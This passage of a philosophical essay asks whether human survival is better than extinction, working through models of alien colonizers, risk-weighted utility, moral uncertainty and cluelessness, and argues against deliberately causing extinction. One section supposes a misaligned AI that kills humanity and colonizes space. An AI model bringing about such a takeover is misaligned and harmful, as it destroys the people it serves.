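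A species descended from today's mammals would share much of our biology, including pain and probably care for its young. It might therefore treat other beings about as well or as badly as we do, which would put x near 1. With p below 1, the pessimist's conclusion would still hold, but extinction would prevent less harm than it first seemed to.

### Whether aliens would be worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect aliens to be worse than humans by our standards, because what we would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain. They acknowledge that several readers of a draft expected their own reflected values not to depend on such things. Tomasik also thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilization. People are much more empathetic than most animals, which he attributes partly to parental impulses and trade. But he recognizes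 that any species with advanced technology would probably share some of these influences.

As evidence against humanity, DiGiovanni also cites the growth of factory farming, the genocides of the last two centuries, and the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's work on how humans are unusually prone to planned aggression compared with other primates. This evidence concerns a single species, so it cannot show how humans compare with other civilizations.

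Aliens could also cause less suffering than humans without being kinder. Tomasik points out that people tend to simulate minds like their own, so simulations run by humans are more likely than alien ones to contain what we would recognize as suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that alien civilizations might often look neutral to us, since they may create little that we value or abhor. In that case x could be well below 1.

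Tomasik worked out two thresholds for p, and both follow from x > 1/p. He first supposes that humans with humane values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and aliens 1 unit. Aliens are then twice as harmful, so human colonization is better if p is greater than 0.5. He then adds a 50% chance that humane values lose control of Earth's colonization, to a rogue AI or to evolutionary pressure, in which case it would be as bad as the aliens'. The expected human harm rises to

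0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Aliens are now only 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as harmful, so p must be greater than 0.75.

In a further version, aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to a rogue AI, and such an AI does k units of harm whoever built it. If the chance of losing control is 50%, p must exceed (k + 0.5)/(k + 1). The threshold is 0.5 if rogue AIs do no harm, 0.75 if they do 1 unit and 0.95 if they do 9. It rises because the more harm rogue AIs do, the less it matters that humans who kept control would be kinder than aliens who did.

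Tomasik found it hard to defend a probability above 75% that aliens would colonize our part of the universe if we didn't. He last revised his essay in 2019, two years before Hanson and colleagues published a model that implies a much higher figure.

These calculations assume that human colonizers would keep aliens out. If both colonized the same region, humanity's survival would add a competitor, which Tomasik warns could be dangerous. The competitors might fight or make threats that lead them to cause suffering on purpose. They might also trade, and he suggests that humans could persuade some aliens to treat the minds in their simulations better.

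### Counting happiness as well as suffering

The threshold uses one number for the harm each civilization does, so it hides how much happiness is in the balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz separate the two. Let V be the value that human colonization would create and D the disvalue. They assume that others would have a worse ratio of value to disvalue, equal to r times the human ratio V/D, with r between 0 and 1. Others would also create less of both in total, namely a(V + D), with a between 0 and 1. Writing k for rV/D, the net value of colonization by others is

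a(V + D) × (k − 1)/(k + 1).

Multiplying this by p gives the value of extinction.

Suppose a mild pessimist expects human colonization to create 8 units of value and 10 of disvalue, a net of −2. If r and p are both 0.5, the others' ratio of value to disvalue is half the human ratio of 0.8, or 0.4. If they create as much in total as humans would (a = 1), their 18 units divide into about 5.1 of value and 12.9 of disvalue, a net of −7.7. Since they have a 50% chance of coming, extinction is worth about −3.9. Survival is therefore better than extinction by about 1.9, even though the human future is net negative.

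If others create only a fifth as much in total (a = 0.2), their net value is about −1.5 and the value of extinction is −0.8, so survival is worse by about 1.2. Survival becomes the better outcome once a exceeds about 0.52. A pessimist who expects aliens to be indifferent to everything we care about should therefore worry about them less than one who expects them to run a harsher version of human civilization.

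Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that pessimists should become considerably less negative about preventing extinction. Pessimists should become less negative whenever the alternative to human survival is bad, but whether survival becomes better than extinction depends on how much weight they give suffering. The table keeps the figures above, with a = 1, and changes only that weight.

| Weight on suffering | Human colonization | Colonization by others, if it happens | Gain or loss from survival |
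|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −7.7 | +1.9 |
| 2 | −12 | −20.6 | −1.7 |
| 10 | −92 | −123.4 | −30.3 |
| Happiness ignored | −10 | −12.9 | −3.6 |

With a weight of 1, other colonizers are almost four times as harmful as humans, and half of the difference is because they create less happiness. If we ignore happiness, they are only 1.3 times as harmful, which is too little to change the conclusion when p is 0.5. On these figures, the possibility of worse colonizers changes the conclusion for someone who thought the future was slightly bad, but not for someone with a strongly suffering-focused view.

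Accounting for colonization by others can raise or lower the value optimists place on human survival. If human colonization would create 10 units of value and 8 of disvalue, its net value is +2. With r = 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, colonization by others is bad, so the gain from survival rises to about 4.1. With r = 0.9, colonization by others is also good, and the gain falls to about 1.5.

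### How likely other colonizers are

The traditional way to estimate the number of alien civilizations is the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form and the share of planets where life begins. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) points out that the equation can give almost any number, depending on the assumptions. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when so many planets seem habitable.

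In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used a range of values for each factor instead of a single guess. Suppose there is an even chance that the galaxy holds a thousand other civilizations or none. The average is 500, which makes the silence puzzling, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. An estimate of p has to be based on the probability of each outcome, not on the average number of civilizations.

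The chance that other civilizations exist depends heavily on how one models the origin of life. In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), changing the model lowers the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. The paper's simplest estimate sets the expected number of civilizations at one because we know of one. If civilizations arise independently, there is then a 63% chance of at least one and a 26% chance of at least two, so given that we exist, the chance of others is about 42%. The weak point is the starting estimate, since any observers will count at least their own civilization, however rare civilizations are. Other civilizations would also have to expand and reach our region to affect p.

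Hanson and colleagues instead start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early. If life must pass through n hard steps to become advanced, and each usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting roughly 2,000 times as long, so nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future. They calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

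Their explanation is that civilizations like ours can only appear before a deadline, which is the arrival of "grabby" civilizations. Grabby civilizations expand quickly, last until another grabby civilization displaces them, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there. Because we see no such regions, they must expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. If they were slower, their territory would probably fill much of our sky. The model implies that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

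If the model is right, p is close to 1, because others would eventually take nearly all the space that humans left empty. Human survival would then mostly affect who controls our region, and would have much less effect on how much of the universe is colonized. But the model assumes that grabby civilizations exist and estimates how common they would have to be to explain why we are early. If planets around small, long-lived stars can almost never support advanced life, we are not so early and the explanation loses much of its support. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection requires ruling out nearly all small stars, not just treating them as less suitable.

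*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that we could easily see alien civilizations expanding through space. One survey looked for galaxies in which a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious cases. This suggests that conspicuous galaxy-wide civilizations are rare or absent, but the survey could have missed machines that spread quietly.

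*Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates p more directly, as the share of humanity's potential resources that others would take if humans never colonized space. The estimate depends on one's decision theory. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, while evidential decision theory also considers what the choice is evidence for. In a large enough universe, everyone alive today may have exact copies who make the same choices. An evidential decision theorist therefore acts as if choosing for all of them, which gives more weight to worlds with more copies. These tend to be worlds where civilizations are common, so aliens would take most of what humans left.

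The post applies this reasoning to two earlier estimates of how common such civilizations are, Finnveden's (2019) and Cook's (2022). The last column of the table applies x > 1/p to its results.

| Estimate | Decision theory | Share that others would take | How many times as harmful others must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Evidential | 84% | More than 1.2 |
| Finnveden | Evidential | 64% | More than 1.6 |
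| Cook | Causal | At most about 50% | At least 2 |
| Finnveden | Causal | At most about 1% | At least 100 |

The 84% figure comes largely from giving extra weight to worlds where aliens are common, so it is not the probability that aliens exist. Someone who uses causal decision theory considers only the direct effects of their choices and has no reason to add that weight. The post's guess is that 84% falls to about 79% after accounting for the stars that would burn out before anyone else used the resources. Under causal decision theory, p could be almost anything from near zero to one half on these two estimates, and higher if the grabby model is right.

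### An AI that outlives humanity

If a misaligned AI kills everyone, colonization from Earth may still continue. The AI could start as soon as humans would have, so delay wouldn't put any region out of reach. Tomasik argues that an AI capable of causing extinction would have to be generally intelligent, and would therefore probably do science, build industry and expand. For this kind of extinction p is close to 1, and the outcome depends on whether the AI would do more harm than humans.

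Claim A, that human survival makes astronomical suffering more likely, is also much weaker here, because an AI could cause such suffering even with no humans alive, by filling a galaxy with experiments and sentient workers.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that, on nearly all moral views, colonization guided by human values would be better than colonization by an AI with arbitrary ones. Tomasik is less sure. He expects AIs that maximize paperclips to be less humane than a friendly AI, and thinks some would cause significantly more suffering. Others might cause less, especially AIs whose goal is to minimize something, such as cancer or death. DiGiovanni tentatively thinks that misaligned AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans. For instance, a paperclip maximizer wouldn't find nature beautiful and fill planets with wildlife, or make anyone suffer out of spite.

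These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an AI could be worse than humans overall while causing less suffering. Suppose that human colonization creates 8 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while AI colonization creates no happiness and 5 units of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, the human future is worth −2 and the AI future −5, so human survival is better. Someone who counts only suffering compares −10 with −5 and prefers the AI future.

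The value of extinction therefore depends on its cause. If the universe would stay empty after a pandemic, a person who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would judge survival to be 2 units worse than extinction by pandemic but 3 units better than extinction by AI. A single average value for extinction would hide this difference. Preventing a pandemic also doesn't guarantee a human-controlled future, because humanity might still lose control to an AI. Tomasik's 50% chance that humane values lose control reflects this possibility.

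### Cosmic rescue missions

Besides the wildlife left on Earth, there may be animals on other planets whose suffering nobody will relieve if humanity dies out. *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* (Pearce, 2025) asks whether Earth's descendants would have a duty to help them. The philosopher David Pearce wants to redesign life so that less intense bliss guides behavior instead of pain, first on Earth and then wherever natural selection has produced suffering. On his website, HedWeb, he grants that such a mission has "a distinct air of science fiction".

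Pearce recognizes that there may be nobody to rescue, because life may exist only on Earth, or evolution elsewhere may not have produced creatures that suffer. He thinks human spacefaring is unrealistic, so machines would have to do the work. They would either end life on a planet or reprogram it, and he considers ending it politically unacceptable. He also believes that digital computers cannot be conscious, because they cannot bind separate pieces of information into a unified experience. If he is right, the machines would need a physical sign of suffering to tell which creatures feel it, and nobody has found one.

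If Pearce is right that digital computers can't be conscious, the case for survival becomes stronger for a pessimist, because the vast numbers of suffering digital minds that make the future look dangerous could never exist. If he is wrong, the rescuers sent to relieve suffering elsewhere might suffer too, and the civilization that sends them could create far more suffering at home than they relieve.

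Tomasik, who credits Pearce with the phrase "cosmic rescue missions", doubts that many would take place. Most alien life may be no more complex than bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien ecosystems alone, and other people might be unwilling to spend the energy unless they also wanted a planet's resources. DiGiovanni replies that helping would take relatively few of an advanced civilization's resources, and that mining planets might reduce wild populations as a side effect, as cities probably have on Earth. But he fears that people who thought life was good would try to help aliens by multiplying them.

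The amount of suffering anyone could relieve is also limited. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. Even if every one had a planet with as much animal suffering as Earth, ending all of it would relieve only 100 billion Earths' worth. On the earlier assumption that computers and living things produce equal experience per watt, minds using 1% of the output of three Sun-like stars would have more experience than life on all those planets. If those minds fared as badly as the animals, their suffering would cancel the benefit of ending the animals' suffering across the galaxy.

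Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a wider range of things that survivors might improve. We may find that fundamental physics has some form of experience, that we live in a simulation and can affect what lies outside it, or that we can influence agents elsewhere in the universe by cooperating with them at a distance. They think most of the expected benefit comes from possibilities nobody has thought of yet. But such discoveries could also give people new ways to do harm. Tomasik expects that most people who discovered vast new computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

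Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a rough estimate for someone who cares only about reducing disvalue, and they call its inputs wild guesses. They consider only resources that future agents use for altruistic or anti-altruistic ends.

1. There is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things that matter morally.
2. If so, 25% of altruistic effort goes to relieving the suffering among them, and the rest to creating new value.
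3. Altruistic effort is 40 times as great as anti-altruistic effort, which creates suffering.
4. A unit of effort relieves as much suffering in one case as it creates in the other.

They treat the anti-altruistic share of resources as 1/40, or 2.5%. The share that relieves suffering is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.975, or about 5%, so survivors would relieve about twice as much suffering as they create. DiGiovanni accepts every figure except the ratio of 40 to 1. With his upper limit of 10 to 1, 4.5% of the resources relieve suffering and 10% create it, so survivors would create more than twice as much suffering as they relieve.

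The break-even ratio is about 21 to 1, and nobody can say whether the future's ratio will be above or below that. The other guesses matter just as much. If the chance that the universe already contains things that matter is 10% instead of 20%, the break-even ratio rises to about 40 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also call their result an upper bound, because there may be too little existing suffering to use up a quarter of all altruistic effort.

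The estimate leaves out new suffering that people create as a by-product of other aims. Suppose future agents use nine times as many resources for those aims as for altruism and cruelty combined. At 40 to 1, by-products would cancel the benefit if each unit of those resources caused about 0.3% as much suffering as a unit spent on deliberate cruelty. If deliberate effort is 1,000 times as effective as accident, the figure is only 0.1%, and survivors still relieve more suffering than they create. If it is 100 times as effective, the figure is 1%, and by-products alone outweigh everything the rescuers achieve.

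Rescue missions and the threat of worse colonizers can together strengthen the case for human survival. If there is a 50% chance that others would colonize space in our place, and we ignore rescue missions, those others must be more than twice as harmful as humans for survival to be better. If survivors would relieve enough existing suffering to offset 30% of the harm they cause, and others would relieve none, the threshold falls from 2 to 1.4 times as harmful. But both considerations depend on life being common. If Earth is the only planet with animals, there is nobody to rescue and no aliens to forestall. Unless an AI or another species from Earth colonizes space in our place, the pessimist must then compare the human future with a universe that is empty beyond Earth.

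## Deciding when we do not know whether the future is good

Whether human survival is better than extinction depends on guesses about future rulers, digital minds and aliens, and fairly small changes in those guesses can reverse the answer. People who accept this still have to decide whether to help prevent extinction. A common suggestion is to keep humanity alive for now and let later generations, who will know more, decide whether to settle space.

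### Leaving the decision to later generations

Our descendants can choose not to colonize space if they conclude it would be bad, but nobody can reverse extinction. Survival therefore has option value, the value of leaving a decision open for people who may know more later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this value is real but fairly small.

To use the option well, later generations would need good values and an accurate idea of what colonization would be like, and they would have to give up whatever wealth expansion offered. They would also have to stop everyone else from expanding. If 1,000 groups could launch ships and each independently had a 99.9% chance of holding back, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did. DiGiovanni adds that a civilization would have much less power to stop once it had begun to spread.

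A bigger problem is that those who run the worst futures would expand anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for colonization in four cases, which combine two views we might accept after careful reflection with two kinds of actors who might control the future. The view is either suffering-focused or balanced, meaning that it also values creating good things. The actors are either indifferent or good, meaning that they share whichever view we would accept.

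| | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | +100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good actors who accepted the suffering-focused view would decline to colonize, which changes the value of that case from −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option is therefore worth 2.5, but the expected value of survival is still negative. Indifferent actors would colonize space regardless. If they also declined whenever colonization was bad, the average would be +25 and the option would be worth 28.75, so their indifference removes more than 90% of its potential value.

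The option can still matter in a close case. Suppose the two moral views remain equally likely but the chance that good actors take control varies. Survival then has positive expected value if that chance is above 54% without the option, or above 51% with it, so the option changes the verdict only for people whose estimate lies between those figures.

In another model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the value of the future a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, and found an option value of 0.07. If the possible values form a bell curve centered on zero, rulers who always declined to colonize when it was bad would add about 0.22, roughly three times the model's estimate for real rulers. An option value of 0.07 would give someone whose estimate was otherwise zero a slight reason to favor survival, but it would not be enough for someone whose estimate was −0.2.

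Option value also depends on why a person is unsure about the future. Someone who trusts future people but doesn't know which moral view is right can expect them to make a better choice. Leaving the choice to them doesn't help if the worry is that they won't be altruistic. A person who is already sure of their moral view can expect later generations to discover useful facts, but no moral insights that would improve the decision.

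### Uncertainty about which moral view is right

Averaging the four cases also averages two moral views, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers call this method maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued that people who use it should often follow the total view when populations are very large, even if they think that view is probably false. On the total view, if people in new settlements have good lives, the value of settling space grows without limit as settlements multiply. On several rival views, settlement is bad, but the harm never exceeds some fixed amount.

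Suppose each settlement is worth +1 on the total view, while the whole expansion is never worse than −1,000 on a rival view. Someone who gives the total view a 1% chance of being right and the rival 99% should favor expansion if 0.01n is greater than 990, where n is the number of settlements. The total view therefore outweighs the rival once there are more than 99,000 settlements.

DiGiovanni replies that this argument cannot defeat a suffering-focused total view, because the harm that view attributes to expansion also grows without limit. Suppose each settlement contains 3 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. It is worth +2 on the symmetric view, and 3 − 10, or −7, if suffering has a weight of ten. If c is the probability of the second view, expansion is good when

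2(1 − c) > 7c,

which means that c must be below about 22%. The number of settlements has dropped out, so a larger future does nothing to favor the symmetric view. DiGiovanni acknowledges that Greaves and Ord were not trying to refute suffering-focused views. His reply limits how far other people can extend their result.

The 22% threshold also assumes that the two views agree on the value of a unit of happiness. If they instead agree on the badness of a unit of suffering, the second view values each settlement at 0.3 − 1, or −0.7, and the threshold rises to 74%. This is the problem of scale that Rozendal found. Someone who gives the suffering-focused view a 50% chance falls between the two thresholds, so they cannot reach a verdict without choosing a scale.

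William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord observe that some plausible views hold that relieving suffering matters more than promoting happiness, while no reasonable view holds that it matters less. Averaging the views therefore gives suffering at least slightly more weight than happiness. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the two matter equally and a 10% chance that suffering matters ten times as much, suffering gets an average of 1.9 times the weight of happiness. DiGiovanni concludes that moral uncertainty should make people with symmetric views less enthusiastic about preventing extinction, and people with strongly suffering-focused views less opposed to it.

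The method fails for lexical views, which give extreme suffering unlimited weight, so even a tiny chance that one of them is true would decide every question. DiGiovanni doesn't accept that result. He compares it with absolute moral prohibitions, which few consequentialists would obey merely because they might be valid. But without a principled limit on how much an extreme view can count, we cannot use the method to decide how to treat a small but serious doubt about whether happiness can outweigh torture.

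### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Richard Pettigrew rejects a premise that optimists and pessimists about the future usually share, that the better policy is the one with the higher expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he grants that happiness and suffering count equally and that a good future is much more likely than a terrible one, then works out what follows for someone averse to risk.

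He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak called risk-weighted expected utility. To value a gamble with outcomes u₁, u₂ and u₃, ordered from worst to best, one starts with the worst and adds each possible improvement:

u₁ + R(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and p₃ is the probability of getting u₃. If R leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = pᵏ, with k greater than 1, R shrinks the probabilities of improvement, so bad outcomes count for more.

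In Pettigrew's example, a birdwatcher can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure. The second trip has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but it seems reasonable to choose the first. If k is 1.5, which Pettigrew calls a moderate level of caution, she values the second trip only as much as seeing 35 new species for certain.

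He applies the same rule to four possible futures. The long ones last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time. The unit of value is a year of extremely happy life. The last column shows each future's weight when k is 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
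| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the miserable one gets almost five times as much weight. Suppose a charity lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three futures gain in proportion to their original probabilities. Expected value rises by about a billion years of happy life, but risk-weighted value falls by about 9 million. By the risk-weighted measure, a charity that raised the probability of a peaceful extinction by the same amount would therefore do better. On these figures, the verdict reverses when k is about 1.41, so anyone who would accept 37 species for certain over an even chance of 100 is cautious enough to favor the second charity.

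Pettigrew shows that the reversal still holds under many changes to the model. It doesn't depend on the probability of extinction or on how much the charities can change it. Adding animals and digital minds makes no difference if they multiply the value of every future equally. Art and knowledge could make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. But multiplying the happy future's value by as much as 2.5 doesn't change the result at k = 1.5, and neither does multiplying it by eight at k = 1.6.

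Pettigrew also considers Ord's argument that we have a duty to past generations not to let humanity end, because that would destroy the legacy they handed down. He answers that those generations presumably wanted humanity to continue in a way they would have considered good, so we have no duty to them to bring about a universally miserable future. This answer is convincing about the miserable future, but the duty might still favor survival if past generations would have accepted a small risk of misery for the sake of a good future.

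The reversal depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If the happy future is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one and k is 1.5, survival comes out better once the happy future's probability exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If the happy future has a 10% chance, survival comes out worse only if the miserable one has a chance of about 3% or more. An optimist who thinks a very good future is reasonably likely can therefore be as cautious as Pettigrew's birdwatcher and still want humanity to survive.

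Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anyone should work toward extinction. He expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject either the longtermists' theory of what is good or the idea that consequences determine what is right. He says he does not know which conclusion to draw, and hopes only that people will think more carefully about how risk should affect moral decisions.

### Whose attitude to risk counts

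Pettigrew thinks his argument may apply even to people who don't mind risk, because the decision-maker's own attitude to risk may not be the only one that matters. He imagines the leader of eight climbers who are roped together and would be badly injured in a fall. She can't consult the others, but she knows that five of the eight would continue to the summit and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that people who make dangerous choices for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who is indifferent to risk might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

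Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the climbing case. The leader may just have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a surgeon can perform a risky operation that a patient has agreed to, even if the surgeon doesn't know how the patient feels about risk in general. But future people can't consent, so this explanation doesn't by itself show that gambling with their lives is acceptable.

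Another difficulty is that our choices affect who will exist and what their attitudes to risk will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child in their twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child in their thirties, who is certain to have a satisfied life. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up to love risk. If the parent has the first child, waiting would have been better by that child's attitude to risk. If the parent waits, the gamble would have been better by the second child's attitude. A rule that judges the choice by the attitude of the child who results therefore makes either choice wrong, so it can't guide the decision.

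Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also point out that hastening extinction may be a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Whatever one's attitude to risk, moving probability from the miserable future to a better future in which humanity survives does more good than moving the same amount to extinction. In Pettigrew's model with k = 1.5, a charity could match the gain from hastening extinction by moving one part in 170,000 of the miserable future's probability to the middling one. A charity with such precise control is hard to imagine, but so is one that can bring about a peaceful extinction. The risk-averse argument therefore supports making terrible futures less likely much more strongly than it supports ending humanity.

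### Optimism and judgment calls

Averaging over moral views and weighting bad outcomes both require probabilities, and some critics doubt that anyone's probabilities for the far future can be trusted. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (2025), Buhler defines judgment calls as intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. Buhler argues in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025) that believing extinction prevention is good for the long-term future depends on many such calls. Two experts could know every argument about aliens and future values and still disagree because they weigh those arguments differently.

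Buhler suspects that evolution shaped the optimists' intuitions. People who felt that having more children was good would have left more descendants, whether or not the distant future would be good. If this explains the optimists' confidence, it is weak evidence that the future will be good. Buhler doesn't claim that this makes pessimism correct, and pessimists also rely on judgment calls.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that all reasoning begins from beliefs that nobody reached by reasoning. Evolution also disposes people to think that pain is bad, and that belief is true. He thinks we should examine our starting points but may keep those that still seem right, including the belief that everyone dying would be bad.

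Chappell is right that a belief can have an evolutionary cause and still be true. But people feel directly how bad pain is, while nobody has experienced the total welfare of the next billion years. The intuition that extinction would be bad gets much of its force from how terrible everyone's death would be for the people who died. It is much weaker evidence about whether the lost future would have contained more happiness than suffering.

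### An estimate of zero and no estimate at all

Someone who distrusts all these judgment calls might conclude that the far future has an expected value of zero, as in the strongest version of *Axiological Cluelessness*. On that view, preventing extinction is good because of what people alive today would lose.

An advantage that would break an exact tie doesn't settle the question when we have no defensible estimate of the future's value. Suppose one reasonable set of assumptions makes the future worth 10¹⁴ years of good life, another makes it worth −10¹⁴, and nothing favors either set or any particular average of the two. People alive today would lose roughly 4 × 10¹¹ years if humanity went extinct. Adding those years to the value of survival changes the two figures to about 1.004 × 10¹⁴ and −0.996 × 10¹⁴, so survival is still good on one set of assumptions and bad on the other.

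DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this is our real situation. "Unawareness" covers consequences nobody has thought of and outcomes we can describe only vaguely, such as a takeover by misaligned AI. He proposes evaluating each action under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details, and judging one action better than another only if it does better under all of them.

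DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument into three premises.

1. To prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone affected, we need reason to expect that an ideally informed version of ourselves would assign it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no reason to expect that version of ourselves to favor either action.
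3. Our understanding of the consequences across the universe is that vague for every pair of actions.

If all three are true, concern for total welfare gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other. This goes further than DiGiovanni's reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in which he argued that preventing s-risks looks more promising than preventing extinction. If the newer argument is right, total consequences would not support that preference either.

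MacAskill has argued that the consequences we don't foresee are as likely to be good as bad, so they should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. Discovering a new consequence often changes what people should expect from the undiscovered ones. Even if they were right to expect those to cancel exactly before the discovery, they would usually be wrong to expect it afterward. This is a good objection to assuming perfect balance, but it doesn't show that every estimate is equally reasonable.

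Intuitions could justify a choice if we knew they were even slightly better than chance, but we do not know this. Forecasters have some success over a few years, but the forecasts here concern advanced AI and civilizations spread across space, and nobody can check the results. DiGiovanni also points to past cases in which new considerations reversed earlier conclusions about how to do the most good. For example, the possibility that aliens might colonize space if we do not can reverse such a conclusion.

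Another reply is that people also lack complete information when they choose a doctor, yet nobody thinks this makes the choice impossible. DiGiovanni accepts that we can compare everyday options, because we understand how they work and have seen similar choices turn out well. He thinks a comparison fails when its result depends on arbitrary guesses about missing details. This distinction is reasonable, but it is hard to say where ordinary uncertainty ends. His third premise requires every comparison of total consequences to fail in this way, even between an action that seems obviously good and one that seems obviously bad.

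*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* raises a different objection. The first premise concerns the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, which we might be able to predict indirectly. For example, a patient can have good reason to expect a doctor to recommend a treatment without understanding how it works. But patients can learn from doctors' past recommendations, whereas no one has seen an ideally informed evaluator judge the value of humanity's survival.

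Defenders of precise estimates also warn that people who cannot rank their options may make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Someone who cannot rank A and B might trade A for B, and then trade B for a slightly worse version of A. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people must ignore their earlier choices. Someone who remembers having had A can refuse the second trade. This avoids repeated losses but gives no guidance on whether to choose A or B.

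If DiGiovanni is right, the claim that the future is worse with humanity than without it is as unjustified as the opposite claim, because both compare total consequences. A person could still have other reasons to act, such as honesty, compassion or duties to people alive today. Those reasons might favor preventing a pandemic, but they don't depend on any estimate of what humanity will do over the next billion years.

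## What the argument implies for action

If humanity's survival lowers expected value, making survival less likely would seem to do good. In *Discussion Thread*, the comment page of an online debate held in March 2025, one participant wrote that the far future looked net negative on average. Another asked why they did not then work to increase extinction risk. The answer was that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people.

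Tomasik and DiGiovanni both defend versions of the pessimistic argument but reject that step. DiGiovanni's practical conclusion is only that people may reasonably decline to work on preventing extinction and would do better to prevent s-risks. He argues that under duty-based moral theories, this choice is no more wrong than giving less to charity than one could.

### The case against causing extinction

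Ordinary morality forbids killing innocent people for the sake of a better overall outcome, and DiGiovanni expects most duty-based theories to object strongly to deliberately raising extinction risk. He also appeals to moral uncertainty. A pessimist who acted on a mistaken forecast, or on too high a weight for suffering, would have killed eight billion people and perhaps destroyed a good future, with no way to undo it. The forecasts can't justify such an act, because a small change in one probability can reverse their conclusion.

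Pessimists also have reason to fear catastrophes that humanity survives. Making the world more dangerous is much more likely to damage civilization than to cause extinction. In the worked example where the terrible future is worth −20,000, each extra percentage point of extinction risk avoids an expected loss of 1.1. Suppose that point comes with a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives. If such a catastrophe raises the survivors' chance of a terrible future from 1% to 1.055%, it cancels the gain. Wars and collapses tend to make people more frightened and less cooperative, so an increase of that size is plausible.

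Tomasik argues for cooperation mainly because he expects somebody to continue developing advanced technology whatever its critics do. He thinks those who continue will end up with most of the world's power and will tend to be the people who most want to settle space. Critics have a tiny chance of defeating them completely, but a much better chance of getting part of what they want by bargaining. With invented numbers, a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering that colonization would cause prevents 1% of it in expectation, while a 50% chance of an agreement that removes a fifth of it prevents 10%. Tomasik adds that cooperation also helps if he is wrong about colonization and technology turns out to prevent more suffering than it causes.

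Tomasik compares the relationship between people who want to reduce suffering and supporters of space colonization to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side can cooperate or defect in choosing which projects to fund, which positions to take and which policies to support. In a single round, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated game, the most successful strategies were never the first to defect. Tomasik concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should not defect first, though they may withdraw cooperation for a time if supporters of colonization ignore their concerns.

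Hostility would also damage the cause itself. Tomasik points out that violent tactics by a few activists have hurt the reputation of the wider animal movement, and he fears that "suffering reducer" could become a term of abuse in the same way. Nearly everyone now cares about preventing suffering, so those who make it their priority have much goodwill to lose. He calls cooperation arguably the only option for them that does more good than harm. He resisted this view when Carl Shulman first urged it on him, but later accepted it.

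### The world destruction objection

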